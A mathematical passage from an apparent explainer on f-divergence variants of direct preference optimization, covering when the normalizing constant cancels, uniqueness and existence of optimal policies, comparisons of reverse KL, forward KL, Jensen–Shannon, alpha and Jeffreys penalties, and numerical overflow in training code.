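Both halves of the proof compare the objective at two policies, so neither needs convexity. The second half also shows that, with a failing generator, the optimal policy has zeros when reward differences are large relative to β. With smaller differences, the f-DPO formula can still be correct. In the earlier example with half the chi-squared divergence, the optimum was (0.15, 0.39, 0.46), and the slopes u − 1 are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, whose differences match the reward differences exactly. But a direct preference loss is meant for training without a known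 reward, so developers can't check beforehand that the reward differences are small enough.

### Which kinds of feedback let λ cancel

Even for a DPO-inducing generator, the cancellation depends on the data. The reward is β f′(u) + λ(x), so λ(x) cancels whenever the model of human feedback depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, as the Bradley–Terry model does. If σ is replaced with another increasing function, such as the cumulative normal distribution, the loss changes shape but λ(x) still cancels.

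Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, put many published losses into one family. Each is a function of g(u_w) − g(u_l) and a trade-off parameter, where g is an increasing function. DPO uses g = log, and f-DPO uses g = f′ with the same logistic loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the logarithm with a squared error,

(log u_w − log u_l − 1/(2β))²,

and takes as the reward of a response the probability that people prefer it to a random response from π_ref. No Bradley–Terry assumption enters, but the loss still depends only on a difference. Sun et al. (2024), in *Generalizing Offline Alignment Theoretical Paradigm with Diverse Divergence Constraints*, extend IPO to other divergences. They report that a Jensen–Shannon version outperformed IPO in fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model by current standards.

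Rankings of several answers to one prompt also work, as they do in DPO. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, each time picking the best of the answers that are left. For three answers ranked y₁, y₂, y₃, the probability is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)) × e^(r₂) / (e^(r₂) + e^(r₃)).

Substituting β f′(u) + λ for each reward multiplies every numerator and denominator by e^λ, which cancels. In the forward-KL example, the ranking C, B, A has probability 0.49 whether we use the rewards (0, 1, 2) or the slopes (−2.353, −1.353, −0.353). When people only pick the best of several answers, the probability of their choice is the first factor of the ranking probability, so λ cancels there too. It also cancels when people rate how much better one answer is than another, because the rating measures a difference in reward.

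The normalizing constant λ(x) doesn't cancel when people rate single answers. Suppose people approve of an answer with probability σ(r(x, y)). In terms of the policy, this probability is σ(β f′(u) + λ(x)). In the same example, response B has reward 1 and an approval probability of 0.73, but leaving out λ(x) would give 0.21.

If λ(x) is fitted as a free parameter, a single rating per prompt doesn't constrain the policy without a further assumption about λ. When f is convex, any policy with positive probabilities is optimal for the reward β f′(u) + c, for every constant c, so some choice of c makes any such policy fit the rating exactly. Two numerical ratings of different answers to the same prompt do constrain the policy, because subtracting one from the other cancels λ again.

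Methods with an explicit reward model can use single ratings. Wu and colleagues note that their online algorithm for f-divergence penalties extends easily from preferences to noisy ratings. The algorithm first fits a reward function to the feedback, then takes the optimal policy for an adjusted version of that reward. λ therefore doesn't have to cancel from the loss, though it still enters the calculation of the policy.

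When two answers respond to different prompts x and x′, their reward difference contains λ(x) − λ(x′). A second prompt with the same reference probabilities as the forward-KL example but with rewards (3, 4, 5) has the same optimal policy, but its λ is 5.353 instead of 2.353. People would prefer response A to the second prompt (reward 3) over response C to the first (reward 2) with probability 0.73. The f-DPO formula omits the difference of 3 between the constants and gives 0.12. This can matter for conversations because the prompt includes everything said so far, so answers that follow different histories are answers to different prompts, even if the user's last message was the same.

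## What the invertibility of f′ is needed for

Wang and colleagues require f′ to be invertible, but the f-DPO loss doesn't contain the inverse. Rewards and policies are connected by two different maps, and only one of them uses it:

- From policy to reward: r(y) = β f′(u) + constant.
- From reward to policy: π(y) = π_ref(y) (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β), with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one.

The loss needs only the map from policy to reward. Wang and colleagues use the inverse of f′ to solve for the optimal policy, but it cancels when they solve the resulting formula for the reward. Pipano and colleagues avoid the inverse by deriving the reward difference directly from the equality of net gains at the optimum.

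Methods that start from a reward function, such as Wu and colleagues' online algorithm, need the map from reward to policy, but DPO does not use it.

So λ cancels whether or not f′ has an inverse. What the inverse affects is how many policies imply the same rewards.

### Why a strictly increasing slope gives one policy

For a convex f, the slope f′ is invertible exactly when it is strictly increasing. Suppose that it is, and that two policies π₁ and π₂, both positive everywhere, imply rewards that differ by a constant c:

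β f′(u₁) = β f′(u₂) + c for every response,

where u₁ and u₂ are the two policies' ratios for that response. If c is positive, f′(u₁) is larger than f′(u₂) for every response, and since f′ is strictly increasing, u₁ is larger than u₂ as well. Then π₁ gives every response more probability than π₂ does. This is impossible, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. A negative c fails for the same reason with the policies swapped. So c is zero, the slopes are equal, and the two policies are the same.

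This proves that different positive policies imply rewards that differ by more than a constant. For a one-to-one match, every reward function must also have a positive optimal policy. Latham and Moharrami prove that, on a finite response set, a strictly convex penalty always has exactly one optimal policy. If f′(0⁺) = −∞ as well, that policy gives every response positive probability. Conversely, as noted earlier, any positive policy is optimal for the rewards β f′(u) when f is convex.

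If f is strictly convex and differentiable, f′(0⁺) = −∞, and the response set is finite, then classes of reward functions that differ only by a constant correspond one to one with positive policies. Each class contains exactly one reward of the form β f′(u), the one with λ = 0. For reverse KL with f′(u) = log u, this is the result of Rafailov and colleagues with Z(x) = 1.

Given unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, generated by the Bradley–Terry model, the average f-DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied reward differences equal the true ones. Only the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has those differences, so minimizing the loss recovers that policy.

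If f is convex but f′ is constant on some interval, the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to be unique, but this is harmless. One example is f′(u) = log(2u) for u < ½, 0 for ½ ≤ u ≤ 2, and log(u/2) for u > 2. With two equally good responses and reference probabilities of 0.5 each, every policy that gives the first response a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 has zero penalty. All of these policies fit the preferences and are optimal, so the objective has the same value whichever one training finds.

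### A nonconvex generator with three solutions

If f′ rises and then falls, policies that fit the preferences equally well can differ greatly in quality. This can happen with any nonconvex DPO-inducing generator, because its f′ is not invertible. A continuous f′ that never takes the same value twice must either always rise or always fall, and if it starts from −∞ at zero it must rise, which makes f convex.

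Pipano and colleagues use the generator f(u) = (log u)²/2 for their SquaredPO loss. It is related to an approximation John Schulman proposed for estimating the KL divergence from samples, and its second derivative at u = 1 is 1, as for both KL penalties. Its slope, f′(u) = (log u)/u, goes to −∞ as u falls to 0, so the generator is DPO-inducing. But the slope peaks at u = e, where it equals 1/e ≈ 0.368, and then declines towards zero. For example, it has the same value at u = 2 and u = 4, (log 2)/2 = (log 4)/4 ≈ 0.3466.

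Here is a made-up case, which isn't from their paper. There are two responses with reference probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, and the reward of the rare response is higher by 0.3476β. With β = 1, people would prefer the rare response in 58.6% of comparisons. A policy fits these preferences exactly if f′(u) for the rare response minus f′(u) for the common one is 0.3476. Three policies do:

| Probability of the rare response | u, rare response | u, common response | Difference in slopes | Reward minus penalty, in units of β |
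| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0020 | 2.00 | 0.999 | 0.3476 | 0.00045 |
| 0.0041 | 4.09 | 0.997 | 0.3476 | 0.00042 |
| 0.2231 | 223 | 0.778 | 0.3476 | 0.03134 |

(The last column sets the reward of the common response to zero. On that scale the reference policy scores 0.00035.)

All three policies minimize the f-DPO loss, but they differ in the value of the objective from which the loss was derived. That objective has a local maximum at 0.0020, a local minimum at 0.0041 and its global maximum at 0.2231. The policy at 0.0041 therefore minimizes the loss even though every policy close to it has a higher objective value.

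Training usually starts at the reference policy, where the rare response has probability 0.001. Small gradient steps on the loss raise this probability until the slopes differ by 0.3476, which first happens at a probability of 0.0020. Training then stops, and the policy has achieved about 0.3% of the best policy's improvement over the reference.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pipano and colleagues. The optimal policy in the last row satisfies the formula for the reward difference, as it must for a DPO-inducing generator. But the definition of DPO-inducing doesn't require a policy that satisfies the formula to be optimal, and only a convex f guarantees that it is.

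Some policies are also not optimal for any reward. As we raise the reward of the rare response from zero, its optimal probability at first grows slowly, to about 0.0012. When the reward difference reaches about 0.162β, two policies are both optimal, and the optimal probability jumps to about 0.10. No reward difference makes a probability between these two values optimal. With a strictly convex generator and f′(0⁺) = −∞, every positive policy is optimal for some reward.

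The severity of the problem depends on how large the ratios get. The slope (log u)/u is strictly increasing up to u = e, so the uniqueness proof still works if we compare only policies whose ratios all stay below e. A ratio can't exceed 1/π_ref(y), so it always stays below e for a response with a reference probability above 1/e, about 0.37. Almost no complete response from a language model is that likely. If training keeps every ratio below e, the policy it finds is the only solution in that range, but a better policy may exist outside it.

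### Slopes with an upper limit

A strictly increasing f′ may have an inverse that isn't defined for all real numbers. The forward-KL slope, −1/u, is always below 0, and the Jensen–Shannon slope, log(2u/(1+u)), is always below log 2. The equation f′(u) = 1 has no solution for either penalty, so (f′)⁻¹(1) doesn't exist. The alpha-family slope is below 1/α for every positive α. The reverse-KL slope, log u, has no upper bound.

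Write f′(∞) for the upper limit. For the policy formula to make sense, (r(y) − λ)/β must be below f′(∞) for every response, which means

λ > r_max − β f′(∞),

where r_max is the highest reward. Latham and Moharrami include this bound in their theorem. In the three-response example with β = 1, it gives the familiar λ > 2 for forward KL, and λ > 2 − log 2, about 1.31, for Jensen–Shannon.

On a finite response set, the bound causes no difficulty because some λ above it makes the probabilities sum to 1. As λ falls towards the bound, the ratio of the best response's probability to its reference probability grows without limit. The reference probability is fixed and positive, so the response's probability in the formula also grows without limit, and the total passes 1 before λ reaches the bound.

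This argument assumes that some response has the highest reward. An infinite set of responses may not contain one, since rewards can keep increasing while the responses that have them become rarer.

### When no optimal policy exists

Number the responses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let response n have reference probability 2⁻ⁿ and reward 1 − 1/n. The rewards approach 1 but never reach it. Use the forward-KL penalty with β = 0.4. The ratio of response n is then

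u = 0.4 / (λ − 1 + 1/n).

It has to be positive for every n, so λ must be at least 1. Raising λ lowers all the ratios, so the total probability is largest at λ = 1, where u = 0.4n. The total there is

Σ 2⁻ⁿ · 0.4n = 0.4 · 2 = 0.8.

No permitted λ brings the total to 1, and at least 0.2 of the probability has no place to go.

It may seem that some other policy, not given by the formula, could be optimal, but none is. Let v = 0.4n be the ratios at λ = 1. For any policy, log u ≤ log v + u/v − 1, with equality only at u = v. The reward minus the penalty is Σ π r + 0.4 Σ π_ref log u, and inserting the inequality gives

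Σ π r + 0.4 Σ π_ref log u ≤ Σ π (1 − 1/n) + Σ π/n + 0.4 Σ π_ref (log v − 1) ≈ 0.4366.

The first two sums on the right add up to 1 for every policy, so the bound doesn't depend on the policy. A policy would reach the bound only if u = v for every response, but those probabilities add up to only 0.8.

However, policies can come as close to the bound as we like. If a policy uses the ratios v and adds the missing 0.2 of probability to a single response N, the objective is 0.4182 for N = 10, 0.4346 for N = 100 and 0.4364 for N = 1000. Increasing N always raises the objective slightly, so no choice of N is best.

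A larger penalty weight removes the problem. The total at λ = 1 is 2β, so an optimal policy exists when β is at least 0.5. Daunas and colleagues prove that, in general, if some penalty weight allows a normalizing constant, every larger weight does too.

With the same rewards and β = 0.4, the Jensen–Shannon generator used here can place only about 0.43 of the probability, and the squared Hellinger divergence, with generator (1 − √u)², can place at most 6β² = 0.96. Daunas and colleagues list the Hellinger divergence among those that allow a normalizing constant for every penalty weight, but this example shows that it doesn't. The slope of its generator, 1 − 1/√u, is always below 1. The formula for the inverse of that slope, 1/(1 − s)², also gives positive numbers when s is above 1, but the slope at those numbers isn't s, so a policy built from them wouldn't be optimal.

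If f′ has no upper limit and falls to −∞ at zero, this kind of failure requires unbounded rewards. When all rewards are below some number b, no ratio in the formula exceeds (f′)⁻¹((b − λ)/β), so the total is finite for every λ. The total rises without limit as λ falls and tends to zero as λ rises, so it equals 1 for some λ. With unbounded rewards, even reverse KL can fail. For example, if the reference probabilities are 2⁻ⁿ, the rewards are r(n) = n and β = 1, then Z = Σ (e/2)ⁿ, which is infinite.

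### What this means for language models

A language model's response set would be infinite if its texts could be any length, but in practice developers cap the length. Pipano and colleagues, for example, trained with sequences of at most 2,048 tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^9,600 different texts of that length. Because the set is finite, an optimal policy exists for every reward function and every positive β.

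If we keep only the first 100 responses in the infinite example and rescale their reference probabilities to sum to one, an optimal policy exists. Under forward KL with β = 0.4, it gives response 100 a probability of about 0.17, although the reference probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. That response's reward is 0.99, only slightly better than the 0.98 of response 50. Under reverse KL, the optimal probability of response 100 is about four times its reference probability, so it remains negligible.

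Under forward KL, a rare response with a slightly higher reward can receive a large share of the probability because f′ has an upper limit. The extra penalty for adding probability to a response is β f′(u) per unit, which stays below zero however large u becomes.

A simple bound makes this more general. Suppose one response has the highest reward and all others are at least Δ below it. Under forward KL, λ is above the highest reward, so every other response has a ratio below β/Δ. Together the others get less than β/Δ of the probability, and the best response gets more than 1 − β/Δ, no matter how small its reference probability is. The same steps for Jensen–Shannon give at least 1 − 1/(e^(Δ/β) − 1). (Both bounds say something only when they are positive.)

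Suppose the best response has a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, all others have rewards exactly 1 lower, and β = 0.1:

| Penalty | Optimal probability of the best response |
| --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Forward KL | about 0.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | about 0.99995 |

Under reverse KL, this response would need a reward advantage of about 6.9 instead of 1 to reach a probability of one half.

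This is a drawback if the reward model makes mistakes on unusual text, and such mistakes are the main reason for having a penalty. A single strange response with a wrongly high reward can get most of the probability in the forward-KL optimum. Training may never reach that optimum, since an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would almost never encounter a response with probability 10⁻³⁰. In that case, the training procedure protects the model rather than the penalty.

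Large ratios also make the optimal policy sensitive to small errors in the reward. Wu and colleagues bound the regret of their online algorithm, which is the total shortfall of its policies from the optimum over all rounds. The bound is proportional to the largest value of h′/h, where h = (f′)⁻¹. This is the relative rate at which a ratio changes with (r − λ)/β. For reverse KL, h is an exponential and h′/h is always 1. For forward KL, h(s) = −1/s and h′/h equals the ratio u itself, and for Jensen–Shannon it equals u + 1. When the optimum contains a ratio near 10³⁰, as in the table above, the bound is too large to be useful.

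## Divergences that pass: reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha family

A differentiable convex generator is DPO-inducing if its slope f′(u) falls to −∞ as u falls to 0. Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha family for every α ≥ 0 all meet this condition. The Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the two KL divergences, also meets it.

| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Slope f′(u) | Range of f′ | Inverse (f′)⁻¹(s) |
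| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ to ∞ | e^(s−1) |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ to 0 | −1/s |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | log(2u/(1+u)) | −∞ to log 2 | 1/(2e^(−s) − 1) |
| Alpha, α > 0 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | −∞ to 1/α | (1 − αs)^(−1/α) |
| Jeffreys | (u − 1) log u | log u + 1 − 1/u | −∞ to ∞ | 1/W(e^(1−s)) |

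f′ ranges from its limit at u = 0 to its limit as u grows. As α approaches 1, the alpha generator becomes −log u + u − 1, which gives the forward KL divergence. W is the Lambert function. For positive z, W(z) is the number w that solves w e^w = z.

Putting s = (r − λ)/β into the inverse gives the optimal policy. The last column gives the margin m, which is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. The f-DPO loss is −log σ(m).

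| Divergence | Optimal policy | Permitted λ | Margin m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | π_ref e^((r−λ)/β − 1) | any | β (log u_w − log u_l) |
| Forward KL | π_ref β/(λ − r) | λ > r_max | β (1/u_l − 1/u_w) |
| Jensen–Shannon | π_ref / (2e^((λ−r)/β) − 1) | λ > r_max − β log 2 | β log(u_w/(1+u_w)) − β log(u_l/(1+u_l)) |
| Alpha, α > 0 | π_ref (1 − α(r−λ)/β)^(−1/α) | λ > r_max − β/α | (β/α) (u_l^(−α) − u_w^(−α)) |
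| Jeffreys | π_ref / W(e^(1 + (λ−r)/β)) | any | β (log u_w − log u_l + 1/u_l − 1/u_w) |

### How the policies treat good and bad responses

Zhang and Ba (2026) also derive the forward-KL policy in *EMA Policy Gradient* and point out that the penalty acts like continued supervised training on the reference model's own output. Apart from a constant, the objective is the expected reward plus β Σ π_ref log π, where the sum is the expected log-likelihood under π of responses sampled from the reference.

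Under Jensen–Shannon, the ratio is u = 1/(e^x − 1), where x = (λ − r)/β + log 2 is positive for every permitted λ. For a bad response, x is large and u is close to e^(−x), an exponential as in reverse KL. For a good response near the upper limit, x is small and u is close to 1/x, as in forward KL, so the ratio can become very large.

In the alpha family, the ratio π/π_ref for a bad response follows a power law with exponent −1/α as its reward decreases. Setting α = ½ gives twice the squared Hellinger divergence, with generator 2(1 − √u)² and policy π_ref (2β/(2β + λ − r))². The power law gets steeper as α shrinks and becomes the exponential of reverse KL in the limit as α goes to 0.

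In the three-response example with β = 1, the Jensen–Shannon constant solves

0.5/(2e^λ − 1) + 0.3/(2e^(λ−1) − 1) + 0.2/(2e^(λ−2) − 1) = 1.

The only solution above the bound of about 1.31 is λ ≈ 1.527. The ratios are 0.122, 0.419 and 4.067, so the policy is about (0.061, 0.126, 0.813). The slopes log(2u/(1+u)) are −1.527, −0.527 and 0.473, and their differences equal the reward differences.

### Every α from zero upwards

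Wang and colleagues list the alpha family only for α between 0 and 1, with the two KL divergences at the ends, and *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* repeats that range. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't require the upper limit on α. For any positive α, u^(−α) goes to infinity as u falls to 0, so f′ goes to −∞. The second derivative, u^(−α−1), is positive, so f is also strictly convex.

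For α = 2, the generator is (u − 1)²/(2u), half of the one Zhang and Ba list for the Neyman chi-squared divergence. With β = 1, the policy in the three-response example is about (0.246, 0.205, 0.549), so the worst response gets more probability than the middle one. For negative α, f′ has a finite limit at zero, so the generator fails.

Zhang and Ba use a different convention for α. Their value is 1 − 2α in the notation here, which puts Hellinger at 0, reverse KL at 1 and forward KL at −1.

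### Jeffreys, and whether symmetric divergences have a closed form

The Jeffreys divergence also passes, because its slope is the sum of the two KL slopes, and both fall to −∞. More generally, if a convex generator passes, its sum with any other convex generator also passes, which is why mixing chi-squared with reverse KL works.

To invert the slope, let v = 1/u. The equation s = log u + 1 − 1/u becomes v + log v = 1 − s, and taking exponentials gives v e^v = e^(1−s). So v = W(e^(1−s)), where W is the Lambert function. W isn't a combination of powers, exponentials and logarithms, but numerical libraries compute it, and the f-DPO loss doesn't contain it.

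Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, appear to contradict this. They study agents that learn from a fixed dataset and are penalized for moving away from the policy that produced it. They prove that a symmetric divergence, such as Jensen–Shannon or Jeffreys, gives no closed-form optimal policy unless f′ is a multiple of log u plus a constant. Their reason is that λ cannot be calculated from the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

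The disagreement is mostly about what "closed form" means. Zhu and colleagues want a formula for λ too, and λ factors out only for reverse KL, as shown earlier. Forward KL isn't symmetric, and its λ doesn't factor out either, so symmetry isn't the obstacle. A preference loss avoids the problem because λ cancels.

Their appendix contains an error about Jensen–Shannon. They give the correct inverse but apply it to the reward without λ, try to rescale the result, and conclude that no normalizing constant exists. With λ inside the inverse, a normalizing constant exists for every finite set of responses. For two responses, the equation for e^(λ/β) is quadratic.

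Zhu and colleagues propose truncating the expansion of f in powers of u − 1 at second, third or fourth order. The resulting policy formulas still contain an unknown normalizing constant. The truncated generators also have a finite slope at u = 0, so the approximate policy can give low-value actions zero probability. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage for their agents, but a preference loss built on such a generator would no longer recover every reward difference.

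### Equal β does not mean equal strength

The Jensen–Shannon policy (0.061, 0.126, 0.813) is much further from the reference than either KL policy, mostly because its generator has a different scale. When the optimum stays close to the reference, β f″(1) measures the strength of the penalty. The two KL penalties give nearly the same policy there because f″(1) = 1 for both. This second derivative is also 1 for the whole alpha family, but it is ½ for Jensen–Shannon and 2 for Jeffreys. To match reverse KL near the reference, Jensen–Shannon therefore needs twice the β and Jeffreys needs half.

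The table applies this to the three-response example. The last column gives the ratio for an extra response with reward −10 and a reference probability too small to affect the others.

| Penalty | β | Optimal policy | Ratio at reward −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 1 | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 0.000016 |
| Alpha, α = ½ | 1 | (0.195, 0.248, 0.556) | 0.023 |
| Forward KL | 1 | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) | 0.081 |
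| Alpha, α = 2 | 1 | (0.246, 0.205, 0.549) | 0.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 | (0.061, 0.126, 0.813) | 0.000005 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2 | (0.187, 0.244, 0.569) | 0.0018 |
| Jeffreys | 1 | (0.328, 0.308, 0.364) | 0.10 |
| Jeffreys | ½ | (0.203, 0.252, 0.545) | 0.049 |

Once the strengths match, the policies for the three main responses are similar, but the penalties still treat the very bad response differently.

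With the usual normalization of Jensen–Shannon, which is half of the one here, matching reverse KL takes four times the β.

This affects two examples in which Zhu and colleagues compare penalties. In the first, the data contain a common action with value 0 and a rare action with value 0.6 and probability 0.02. They report that the rare action's probability rises to 0.063 under reverse KL and 0.905 under Jensen–Shannon, and conclude that the symmetric Jensen–Shannon penalty is less biased against rare good actions. Their figures fit a penalty weight of 0.5 with the usual normalization, which makes Jensen–Shannon a quarter as strong as reverse KL near the reference policy. When the two are equally strong there, Jensen–Shannon gives the rare action a probability of 0.123. That is still more than reverse KL gives it, but most of the reported difference comes from the weaker penalty.

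In the second example, an action with reference probability 0.01 is terrible, but an error in the estimated values makes it look best. Zhu and colleagues report that this action gets probability 0.072 under reverse KL and 0.519 under forward KL. They also report 0.036 under a symmetric penalty. Their equation labels this penalty JS, but their text discusses the Jeffreys divergence, whose formula gives 0.036. The remaining values below follow from the formulas in this section.

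| Penalty | Probability of the bad action, weight 0.5 | Same, at equal strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Forward KL | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Jeffreys | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| Jensen–Shannon, usual normalization | 0.98 | 0.46 |

Zhu and colleagues call the Jeffreys solution the most stable of the three they compare. At equal regularization strength, reverse KL gives the bad action the least probability, while Jensen–Shannon, which looked best when the rare action was good, gives it a probability of nearly one half.

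### How fast the implicit reward moves

The implicit reward β f′(u) increases with log π(y|x) at the rate β u f″(u). A gradient step on the f-DPO loss therefore pushes log π(y_w|x) up with weight σ(−m) β u_w f″(u_w) and log π(y_l|x) down with weight σ(−m) β u_l f″(u_l). Both weights share the factor σ(−m) β, so their relative size depends on the value of u f″(u) for each response.

| Penalty | β u f″(u) | At u = 0.1 | At u = 1 | At u = 10 |
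| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | β | β | β | β |
| Forward KL | β/u | 10β | β | 0.1β |
| Jensen–Shannon | β/(1+u) | 0.91β | 0.5β | 0.09β |
| Alpha | β u^(−α) | 3.2β (α = ½) | β | 0.32β (α = ½) |
| Jeffreys | β(1 + 1/u) | 11β | 2β | 1.1β |

For every penalty in the table except reverse KL, the factor falls as u rises. If training has made the preferred response ten times as likely as under the reference and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the factor is still the same for both responses under reverse KL. Under forward KL it is a hundred times larger for the rejected response than for the preferred one, and under Jensen–Shannon it is ten times larger.

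Under forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha family, f′ has an upper limit, so raising the winner's probability can also add only a limited amount to the margin. Starting from u = 1, it can add at most β under forward KL, β log 2 under Jensen–Shannon and β/α in the alpha family. With forward KL and β = 0.1, the predicted preference cannot exceed σ(0.1), or 52.5%, if the loser stays at its reference probability.

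Most of the margin must then come from lowering the probability of the losing response. Suppose people prefer y_w in 75% of comparisons, which requires a margin of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The table uses β = 0.1, except for Jensen–Shannon, where β = 0.2 gives the same regularization strength near the reference policy.

| Penalty | u_l if the winner stays at u_w = 1 | u_l if u_w grows without limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
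| Reverse KL | 1/59,049 | no decrease needed |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1/485 | 1/242 |
| Alpha, α = ½ | 1/42 | 1/30 |
| Forward KL | 1/12 | 1/11 |

Under forward KL, the loser's probability must fall to a twelfth of its reference value if the winner's probability doesn't change, and to an eleventh if the winner's probability increases enormously. If the winner's probability doesn't change, reverse KL requires a much larger decrease in the loser's.

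Even ordinary DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely instead of making preferred ones more likely, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation. With reverse KL, the loss favors neither change, so this tendency must come from the data, the model or the optimizer. With the other penalties in the table, the loss itself favors making the rejected response less likely once u_w is above u_l.

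The loss can improve when both responses become less likely. If both log-probabilities fall by the same small amount, the margin changes in proportion to u_l f″(u_l) − u_w f″(u_w), which is zero for reverse KL and positive for the others when u_w > u_l. For example, with forward KL, β = 0.1, u_w = 1 and u_l = 0.5, the margin is 0.1, and halving both ratios raises it to 0.2. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which the comparison gives no information about.

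For every penalty in the table except reverse KL, the factor β u f″(u) grows as the winner's ratio falls. Training then pushes the ratio back up harder, which gives some protection against it falling further.

The same factor determines how strongly the optimal policy reacts to rewards. With λ fixed, raising a reward by a small amount δ raises log u by δ/(β u f″(u)). A penalty whose implicit reward barely responds to a change in log-probability therefore has an optimal policy that responds strongly to a change in reward. The factor 1/(u f″(u)) is the quantity h′/h in the regret bound of Wu and colleagues. Under Jeffreys, it equals u/(1+u), which never exceeds 1.

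The forward-KL optimum is also the reverse-KL optimum for a transformed reward. Zhang and Ba give this reward as −β log(λ − r), up to a constant, and prove that it is increasing and convex in r. Forward KL therefore behaves like reverse KL with the gaps between high rewards stretched. The same is true of the other penalties whose factor falls as u rises. In the three-response example with β = 1, the Jensen–Shannon optimum is the reverse-KL optimum for rewards of (0, 1.235, 3.508).

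### Computing the losses in log space

The probability of a long response is too small for a computer to store directly, so training code works with ℓ = log u. It adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens under each model and subtracts one sum from the other. Up to constants that cancel, the implicit rewards are:

| Divergence | Implicit reward in terms of ℓ |
| --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | βℓ |
| Forward KL | −β e^(−ℓ) |
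| Jensen–Shannon | −β log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) |
| Alpha | −(β/α)(e^(−αℓ) − 1) |
| Jeffreys | β(ℓ − e^(−ℓ)) |

The Jensen–Shannon expression is β log σ(ℓ), which standard log-sigmoid functions compute without overflow for any ℓ. When α is very small, e^(−αℓ) is close to 1, so subtracting 1 loses precision. The library function expm1 avoids this by computing e^z − 1 accurately for z near zero.

Forward KL is the difficult case because e^(−ℓ) = 1/u grows quickly as ℓ falls. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it overflows once ℓ is below about −88.7. A 1,000-token response reaches that limit if the probability of each token falls by an average of 8.5%. In the 16-bit format with a maximum of 65,504, overflow begins at ℓ ≈ −11.1, or an average fall of about 1.1% per token. An alpha penalty overflows when αℓ reaches the same limits, so the 32-bit limit on ℓ is about −177 for α = ½ and about −44 for α = 2.

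If 1/u overflows for both responses, the margin is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and the error can spread to all the model's weights. If 1/u overflows only for the losing response, the loss is zero, but the gradient calculation may multiply zero by infinity.

Very large gradients can appear well before overflow. Suppose the winner has ℓ = −10, the loser has ℓ = 0 and β = 0.1. The forward-KL margin is about −2,203, and the gradient weight on the winner is also about 2,203. Under reverse KL that weight would be 0.07. Trainers usually clip gradients by scaling down the whole batch's gradient, in which case this one pair would determine almost the entire update. Jensen–Shannon avoids the problem because its factor never exceeds β.

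A simple fix is to clamp ℓ so that it can't fall below some value −c. However, f′ is then constant near zero, so the clamped generator fails the test for being DPO-inducing. In practice, a preferred response with ℓ below −c gets no gradient to bring it back up.

It's better to continue the curve along its tangent, which replaces −e^(−ℓ) with −e^c + e^c(ℓ + c) for ℓ below −c. The replacement is linear in log u, so the slope of f still falls to −∞ as u approaches 0 and keeps increasing with u. The modified loss is the exact f-DPO loss of another convex divergence, which behaves like forward KL above the threshold and like a scaled reverse KL below it. With c = 3 and β = 0.1, the gradient weight never exceeds 2.0.

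The 16-bit format bfloat16 has nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, but between 512 and 1,024 in magnitude it can represent only multiples of 4. If code stored two log-probabilities near −700 in this format, ℓ could be wrong by up to 4, and 1/u by a factor of up to 55. The code should therefore also keep these sums in 32-bit precision.

Dividing ℓ by the number of tokens T prevents most overflows but changes the penalty. The division replaces 1/u with u^(−1/T), which is the alpha slope with α = 1/T, apart from a constant and a rescaled β. For responses of 500 tokens, α is 0.002, and the intended forward-KL loss is almost a reverse-KL loss. If the two responses have different lengths, they have different slope functions, and the derivation of the f-DPO loss no longer applies.

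The same large values also arise in reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty. Zhang and Ba show that the gradient of the divergence is the average, over responses from the current policy, of f′(u) times the gradient of log π(y|x). Under forward KL, f′(u) has size 1/u, so a sampled response with a small u contributes a large term. To reduce the noise, they subtract f′(1) from f′(u), which does not change the divergence.

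Wang and colleagues found that PPO became unstable when they put a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty into the reward, and they attribute this to the wide range of values these penalties take. Another possible cause is their printed formula, which averages f(u) over responses from the current policy, whereas an f-divergence averages over responses from the reference. For f(u) = −log u, the printed penalty is minus the reverse KL divergence, so subtracting it would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. If their code followed the printed formula, we can conclude little about forward KL from the instability.

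### Options in the TRL library

TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models with methods such as DPO. For TRL's DPO trainer, Hugging Face lists reverse KL (the default), forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha family, but not Jeffreys. The α setting follows the convention used here and defaults to 0.5, the Hellinger case.

The trainer allows the other divergences only with losses based on the reward difference between the chosen and rejected responses, including the standard logistic loss, a hinge loss and IPO's squared loss. It doesn't allow them with several other losses, including BCO, which trains a classifier to label single responses as good or bad. This is consistent with the earlier result that λ(x) doesn't cancel when responses are rated individually.

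The default β is 0.1 for every divergence, so switching from reverse KL to Jensen–Shannon without changing β may halve the penalty near the reference policy, depending on how the code normalizes the divergence.

The documentation defines the trainer's logged rewards as β log u, which is the implicit reward only for reverse KL. For other divergences, comparing margins across runs requires knowing whether they were computed from log u or f′(u). The logged accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, is the same either way because f′ is increasing.

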